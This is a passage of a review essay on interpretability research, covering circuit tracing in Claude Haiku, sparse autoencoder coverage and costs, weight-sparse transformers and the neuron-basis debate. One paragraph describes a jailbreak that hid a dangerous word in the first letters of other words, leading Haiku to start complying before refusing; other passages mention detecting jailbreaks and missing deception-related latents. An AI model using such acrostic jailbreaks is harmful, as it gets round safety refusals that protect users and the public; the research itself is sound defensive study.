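Because of this selection, we can't infer from the cases how often Haiku plans, reasons in two steps or works backwards. The method is best at finding clear chains of a few nameable concepts, so these are probably overrepresented. The rest of the model's computation might work similarly or be much less tidy. The estimate also doesn't mean that the team understood a quarter of what Haiku does, since they didn't draw their prompts at random from ordinary use, where inputs often run to thousands of tokens.

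The interventions guard against a different problem, a wrong explanation of a chosen case, and the team chose its labels and groups before measuring the results. The cases therefore hold up well as what Lindsey and colleagues call "existence proofs".

In one case, an intervention revealed a mechanism missing from the graph. A jailbreak hid a dangerous word in the first letters of other words, and Haiku began to comply, then refused after its first sentence. In the graph, latents for the start of a new sentence appeared to help trigger the refusal. When the researchers set these latents to zero and held attention fixed, Haiku still refused, and more directly. When they let attention change in response, Haiku kept complying. The latents therefore contributed to the refusal mainly through their effect on attention.

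### Open models and public tools

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published a joint review of circuit tracing. Several groups had rebuilt the method independently. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led development of the Circuit Tracer library. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later Qwen3 4B. EleutherAI released a separate library called Attribute.

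These versions reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense, though they had some gaps and some parts that nobody could interpret. Mechanisms in the small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and in many cases error terms kept the researchers from tracing the important circuit. The replications are good evidence that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's model or code, but weaker evidence about the particular mechanisms, because another model may solve the same problem differently.

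Goodfire chose a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had already worked out, in which GPT-2 completes a range of years with an end date later than the start date. Goodfire's graphs recovered interesting structure for this task, but Goodfire also saw hints that sparse replacement models may divide up a mechanism in different ways.

By the time of the joint review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could also change latents on the site and see the effect, so they could test a graph without writing code.

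Reading the graphs is still slow. Lindsey and colleagues reported that a trained person could often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes but needed one or two hours to understand the overall picture, plus more time for experiments. Two papers from 2026 try to automate this work. *ADAG* generates descriptions of attribution graphs, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses language models to label and group their nodes. The second method produced useful annotations on 15 reference graphs from a single model, but it ignores where each latent is active and which latents affect which, information a human researcher would use.

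Circuit tracing is harder to apply to models that write long chains of reasoning, because it explains one token at a time. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in the written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence, to try to detect text that doesn't match the model's computation. This extends the idea behind the cosine example to longer answers. Still, few published case studies of reasoning models include interventions as detailed as those on Haiku.

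### Counting characters along a curve

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) examines how Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a mechanism that is awkward to describe in terms of latents. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, compare the total with the line width, and judge whether the next word fits.

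Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the character count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Nearby counts have similar activations, and distant ones are easier to tell apart than they would be on a short straight line. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left.

A simplified version with a circle shows why twisting helps. Suppose the model represents a count of c characters as a point at an angle of 2c degrees, and a line width of w characters as a point at 2w degrees. An attention head compares the two points with a dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them and is largest when c = w. If the head first turns the width's point back by 10 degrees, the dot product becomes

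cos(2(w − c)° − 10°)

This is largest when w − c = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain. Together, several heads with different rotations can indicate how much space is left.

A sparse dictionary represents the same curve with a family of latents, each active over a range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The latents are accurate and fairly easy to label. But in an attribution graph, a single rotation of the curve becomes many separate connections between latents, none of which reveals the simple rule behind them all.

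In another part of the joint review, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen describe this problem as transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving the shape in which the model stores it. They suspect the same problem occurs when models add numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show separate latents for particular combinations of digits. Researchers can still use the graph to predict the effect of changing one of these latents, as in the *Polymer* citation, even if the graph doesn't show the general method.

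Other models and tasks don't always have such a neat curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for one in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They tested bracket nesting depth, indentation, table position and number size. Curves with place-cell-like latents appeared when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The twisting was also 4 to 10 times stronger in the Qwen model.

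*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* revisited the original line-break task and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts the breaks. It also found that some automatically written descriptions of SAE latents that track position in the line didn't capture what the latents did.

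## What is missed and what full coverage would cost

The case studies of Haiku explain a few chosen outputs. Several measurements and small experiments indicate how far the same tools are from describing a whole frontier model and what a full description would require.

### Concepts without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They searched for each concept by giving the model a phrase that ended with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label referred specifically to the concept.

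The team then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared whether each one had a latent with how often its name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so its 50% point was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

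Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary split concepts that a smaller one already covers. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Such a combination is little help to someone who wants to monitor a rare concept, because they would have to know which latents to look for.

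These tests also used ordinary phrases, and dictionaries describe unusual text less efficiently. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos, then tested it on stories with a typo in every word. The number of different latents active in layer 6 rose by nearly 30 per cent. Unusual inputs often increased the reconstruction error too. The team used this to flag jailbreaks. A dictionary can therefore look nearly complete on web text but do worse on the strange inputs that safety researchers care about most.

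### Dark matter

Whatever a dictionary fails to capture ends up in the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues had guessed that some of this error was unstructured noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it is predictable. For published autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation x:

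x − x̂ = Bx + r

They call Bx the linear error and the remainder r the nonlinear error.

Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts is useful because missing features should mostly produce linear error. Suppose a dictionary is perfect except that it lacks one feature. The error is then that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. If a linear probe can read the strength from the activation x, a matrix can predict the whole error from x, so any nonlinear error must have another source.

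Depending on the autoencoder, the matrix predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, with L0 held fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to shrink somewhat as dictionaries grew. If the middle-layer trend continues, bigger dictionaries will keep finding missing features but will not remove the nonlinear error. Allowing more active latents reduces that error, but it makes the description less sparse. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

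To test whether linear and nonlinear error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These small gaps are only modest evidence that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. The evidence that nonlinear error matters to the model is stronger. When the team added it back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the amount added. A better algorithm for choosing the active latents and their strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

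### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A dictionary with no reconstruction error could still be misleading. An SAE only describes an activation, but a transcoder replaces a computation, and different computations can give the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

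|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned this solution. Olah then changed the training data so that 5 per cent of it was copies of a single list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a latent that responds to p as a whole and writes all of p to the output, although the original network treats p like any other list. The sparsity penalty favours this memorised answer because it needs only one active latent on p, while the true method needs three.

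For example, suppose this latent has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to the first three outputs, while the other latents stay inactive near p. On p, the strength is 1 and the output is correct. If x₂ drops to 0.9, the original network's first three outputs are (1, 0.9, 1). The latent's strength also drops to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead. An attribution graph for p would need no error terms, but it would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs.

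Olah partly fixed this by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorising latent. But a transcoder can partly meet this objective in an unintended way, by learning latents with large weights that are barely active. Superposition also blurs the Jacobian of a real model, so an exact match may not be desirable. Olah presented these findings as preliminary and low-confidence.

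An ordinary transcoder has to match each layer's output in a single step, which limits how far it can depart from the model's mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests one on a two-layer network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the parts of the XORs, and the second combines them. The CLT gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs using only latents in the first layer, so its circuit skipped the intermediate step. The CLT's loss encourages this because letting an active latent write to one more layer adds much less to the loss than activating another latent.

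In CLT graphs of Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence on the output came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the influence built up steadily across the layers. This suggests that CLTs skip steps in real models too, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows Gemma's true circuits. Experiments on the original model, such as replacing Texas with California in the Dallas prompt, can show that a single explanation has the wrong mechanism. A description of the whole model would contain far too many connections to check this way.

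### Interference weights

Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't make the connections between latents easy to read, because overlapping directions create the large weights between unrelated latents that Ameisen and colleagues found. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use the term "interference weights" for connections that serve no purpose in the model.

The network that stores five features as a pentagon shows how interference weights arise. Its task is to copy each feature to the matching output, which ideally takes five connections of strength 1. But every feature passes through the same two numbers, so each one connects to all five outputs. If each feature's direction has length 1, ten of the 20 unwanted connections have strength 0.31 and the other ten have strength −0.81. In real models, some interference weights are as large as useful ones, so researchers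 can't remove all the interference just by discarding small weights.

Attribution graphs avoid most of this problem because only a small share of latents are active on any one prompt, and a connection from an inactive latent has no effect. But combining many graphs doesn't produce a circuit for the whole model. If a connection appears in none of them, it could be interference, or it could matter on a prompt nobody has tried. Connections that pass through attention also vary in strength depending on where the heads attend on each prompt.

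One way to identify interference is to remove each connection and measure whether the model's predictions get worse. But the number of connections grows with the square of the number of latents. Thirty million latents form about 900 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues worried that they would eventually need billions of latents, and one billion would form a billion billion pairs.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to analyze thoroughly. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, latents and outputs as a separate weight, for a total of 331 million. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", a token that never followed "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affected the output, it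 made the prediction worse.

They then ranked the weights by how much each one changed the model's output probabilities. Removing the lowest 70 per cent increased the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent amounts to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights improved predictions on average.

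More encouragingly, Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model, and finding them would require a compute-intensive measurement of each weight. They concluded that removing interference is necessary but not enough, and that a simple description of the whole model probably requires units other than the tokens and latents they used.

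### The cost of covering every layer

A rough estimate shows how quickly the cost of training grows. An SAE with M latents on activations of n numbers has about 2nM weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training a neural network takes roughly six operations per weight per token. For L layers and T tokens, the total is therefore

operations ≈ 12 × L × n × M × T

A hypothetical frontier model might have 60 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 numbers, and each layer might need a billion latents. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens and found that the required number of tokens grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, a billion latents would need about 600 billion tokens. Each layer's SAE would have 20 trillion weights, and training all 60 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If the language model used 100 billion weights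 per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training all the SAEs would therefore take around 360 times as much computation as training the model, and training just one layer's SAE would take six times as much.

Software that skips inactive latents could reduce this total several-fold. But Templeton and colleagues expected the number of tokens to grow in proportion to the number of latents, which would make the total about four times higher. Doubling the latents therefore roughly triples or quadruples the computation. Doubling the layers doubles the computation for separate SAEs but roughly quadruples it for a CLT. With 60 layers, a CLT has 60 encoders and 1,830 decoders, or about 16 times as many weights as 60 separate SAEs.

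The estimate depends on assumed sizes, but it agrees with what Anthropic said in 2024 after its own largest run. The company called finding a full set of features with its current methods "cost-prohibitive" because it would take vastly more computation than training the model had. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, and that researchers would need much more efficient algorithms.

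Collecting activations is much less of an obstacle. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently, and moved the activations to disk in the background so that the model didn't have to wait. The model only had to read existing text, so it could process many tokens at once. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten of them finished in six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

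The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. Goodfire trained an SAE on them and used its latents to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it. This shows researchers can apply the method to a trillion-parameter model, though 3 billion tokens from one layer are far from full coverage.

At the same speed, collecting 600 billion tokens would take the ten machines about 50 days. If every layer took the same amount of space, storing 60 layers would require about 400 petabytes, less than four times what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2. Running the model once produces activations for all its layers, so extra layers mostly add copying and storage. A large company could plausibly afford this, but training billion-latent dictionaries on the data is a much bigger problem.

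### Long transcripts

Labs train a sparse autoencoder once, but someone has to read the latents again for every new text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that a transcript has as many latent activations as its number of tokens multiplied by L0, so even short transcripts produce thousands to millions. Many of these concern syntax or particular words and reveal little about behaviour.

The problem is much worse for AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. If an agent's transcript has 100,000 tokens and 100 latents are active on each token in each layer, there are 10 million latent activations to examine in one layer and 600 million across 60 layers. Lindsey and colleagues reported one or two hours of work per graph. At that rate, tracing the circuit behind every token would take one person 50 to 100 years of full-time work.

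Researchers can shorten the list, for instance by averaging activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines SAE latents with a language model's summaries of long training episodes. The summaries reveal changes in strategy that are hard to detect from activations alone. But they are based on the visible text, so they can't replace the latents for finding something the text doesn't reveal.

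### Automated labelling and AI agents

At one minute per latent, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to label a billion latents. Only AI could do this much work, and the main question is whether people could trust its labels.

Labels have improved since labs generated them with a single request to a language model. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent explained Gemma 2 latents better than single requests did and found latents related to safety. The paper identifies knowing where to look as a central bottleneck, since even a precise label has limited value if nobody finds the right latent. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces an agent that examines both the text that activates a latent and the latent's effect on the output. The agent saves successful label revisions as skills it can reuse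 on later latents.

Even if automatic labels improve on average, they may still miss what some latents do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the possibility that some latents correspond to abnormal behaviour that doesn't show up in their labels. This would be particularly serious for safety, because searching the labels for words such as "deception" would miss those latents. The paper also cites advice to treat automatic labels only as hypotheses. Testing a label takes more work than writing one, and a full description would contain a billion labels per layer.

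Explaining circuits is harder to automate than labelling latents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tests an automated system on six circuits that human experts had already explained. The system seemed competitive with the experts, but their explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, and comparing final answers didn't show how the system had reached its own. It might also have memorised the published findings or made an informed guess. Matching published answers is therefore weak evidence that the system could explain a circuit nobody has studied, though these flaws don't show that it was bad at the task.

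*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that, on a controlled benchmark, the stronger models usually proposed explanations grounded in evidence. They failed more often at testing those explanations, mainly because their plans left out necessary experiments or their code didn't run properly. The paper recommends using agents to assist human researchers and keeping failed or incomplete experiments visible for people to review.

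Some of these failures look temporary. Coding errors should become rarer as models improve, and agents can already do much of the work of proposing labels and designing experiments. But nobody has correct answers to check explanations of a frontier model against, and better agents won't by themselves provide them. AI could conceivably label a billion latents, but testing a billion billion pairs of them for connections would be too much even for AI. A complete circuit would therefore still require a way to rule out nearly all the pairs without testing each one.

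## Interpreting models without a learned dictionary

Researchers have tried two ways to interpret models without a learned dictionary. One is to train a model without most of its connections. The other is to return to the neurons of an ordinary model, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The work on neurons has led some researchers to doubt that superposition is the right explanation for polysemantic neurons.

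### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

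To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, roughly what a model gets by giving the right token a probability of 86 per cent. They gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the stream. They then trained the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text.

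These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

### How the model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two neurons in the first MLP process the opening mark. One has a positive activation for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.

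The first neuron determines where an attention head in layer 10 attends, and the second determines what it copies. Suppose the first neuron is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, and the second is +1 or −1 at that mark. The head then attends to the opening mark and copies the +1 or −1 to the current position. A positive value makes the model predict a double quotation mark, and a negative value a single one.

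A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also got the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Predicting new errors is a harder test than explaining a prompt whose answer the researchers have already seen.

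### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models, and have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

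*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, unlike those in dense models, but it too studied small models. In a reply to leogao's forum summary, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach could scale to something like a model's "high-level goals and principles", which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

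To learn about models that already exist, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges" at every layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. The training objective also includes how well the pair predicts text when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In a test on two four-layer models, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

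These results are preliminary, and they don't avoid dictionaries entirely. Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. It could have the same reconstruction errors as other SAEs.

### Describing every neuron

The other approach leaves the model as it is. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2, though the company called the explanations imperfect. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did much better on a newer model, describing all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

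Neurons in most current models differ from the simple ReLU kind. They multiply two weighted sums of the stream x, after passing the first through SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can have different meanings. One Llama neuron, for example, responds to the American West Coast with one sign and the East Coast with the other. Researchers call each sign a pole and label it separately.

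The team labelled each pole much as labs label SAE latents, but generated 25 descriptions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity on other passages. The average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. At about 4.6 cents per neuron, describing the whole model would cost roughly $21,000. But Choi and colleagues noticed that some behaviours depended on weaker neuron activations, which the descriptions might not cover.

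### Circuits made of neurons

Even well-labelled neurons would be of little use if every behaviour involved most of them. Earlier comparisons had suggested that circuits made of SAE latents were much smaller than those made of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the difference came largely from how the comparisons were run. Earlier researchers had usually measured the MLP's output, where the second set of weights has already mixed the neurons. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect, which holds non-linear parts fixed as circuit tracing does, closed the rest of the gap.

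The main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. With all but about 200 neurons fixed at their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of that preference.

They also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example. They found 257 important neurons by tracing and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's answer. Suppressing "state" had also made little difference in Haiku. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

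This is a strong result for a method that needs no trained dictionary. But the team chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups they were looking for, and left the other 234 out of the diagram. Some of the 23 also matched their groups only loosely. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem, because even for verb agreement, keeping about 80 per cent of the model's preference took around 100,000 edges.

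### The case that superposition was a misdiagnosis

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the idea of superposition was a mistake and that researchers can study neurons directly. He had helped introduce the idea in *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote.

The Circuits team had found polysemantic neurons in the image model InceptionV1, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If the original had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, a model of the same size should have had the same problem. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars,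 instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

*Zoom In* also described a car feature that was spread across a group of dog neurons, supposedly so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

For language models, the essay offers a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B:

| Share of neuron poles | Finding |
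|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2 to 4% | Not yet understood |

These figures depend on how weak an activation researchers are willing to count, and on what they consider one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more jobs if weak activations count. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata estimates from small samples that the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 per cent when only strong activations count. The essay includes an overall figure mainly because early readers wanted one.

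Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring concepts. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching this happen during training is good evidence for that neuron, but using the explanation more generally makes the 90 per cent figure hard to test, because people can find a link between almost any two topics if they look for one. The InceptionV1 result is more convincing, but that model only sorts photographs into categories. A language model has far more concepts to store, so it has a greater need to share neurons between them.

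### Goodfire's measurements

A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons had activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is a better test than checking whether the texts look alike, because it depends on what the neuron does in the model. Still, they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

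AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. A judge model using these descriptions was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles those passages. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

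In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases.

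Neurons had mixed results on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Like SAE latents before them, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Objections

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other dense families, by 1.4 to 6 times.

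For the largest Gemma 3 model, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas Gemma Scope 2 describes each activation with 10 to 150 latents. This comparison favours the SAEs, because replacing every layer with their reconstructions would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9 per cent. Even so, a person could not follow an explanation with 286,000 parts per token.

Goodfire also left out the model's shared expert, a part of the MLP that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent for the same loss, so the model is still sparse, though less so than the 7.8 per cent figure suggests.

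The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help predict what models do in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. SAEs already do worse on unusual text, and neurons may too. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. That would be a good test of neuron labels, since knowing that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* adds little when the prompt is about the *Titanic*.

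There is also older evidence against using neurons to explain models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image model, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on the main directions of variation in the activations. This result could still fit Cammarata's account, which attributes such problems to older architectures.

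### How much of superposition survives

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular and there are only two of them, so nothing is in superposition. Researchers therefore can't prove or rule out superposition just by checking whether a model's neurons are polysemantic.

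The 2026 evidence counts most against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which models pack unrelated features into the same neurons largely arbitrarily. It is much weaker evidence about the residual stream, which is far more crowded. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 numbers, and the model has 112 times as many neurons. Even if each neuron had exactly one function, many of the directions that neurons write to the stream would have to overlap, unless most neurons wrote combinations of the same few thousand features.

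Linsefors (2026) takes this middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that compressing the neurons too would create more interference than the model could easily correct. Linsefors also cites a result from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. When Goodfire applied a version called VPD to a language model, it found fewer working components in the MLPs than there were neurons. If each neuron did several unrelated jobs, we would expect more components than neurons. This evidence is indirect, because VPD would also find too few components if it merged separate mechanisms.

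*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives direct evidence of interference in the stream. In its one-layer model, 4,096 possible tokens share a stream of only 256 numbers. To finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Three paths lead to the output, one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the MLP, and each gives the highest score to a different wrong token: "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly. A researcher who followed only one path would therefore predict the wrong token. Clean neurons wouldn't remove this problem, since their connections run through the same stream.

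## Use in safety investigations

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several investigations that used SAEs or attribution graphs to explain troubling behaviour. Most are case reports, in which a lab already knew about the behaviour and chose which results to publish. A good experiment can establish that a latent influenced the behaviour, but a case report can't show how often the same tools find nothing or mislead. It also rarely shows that the investigators needed the tools, because nobody repeats the work without them.

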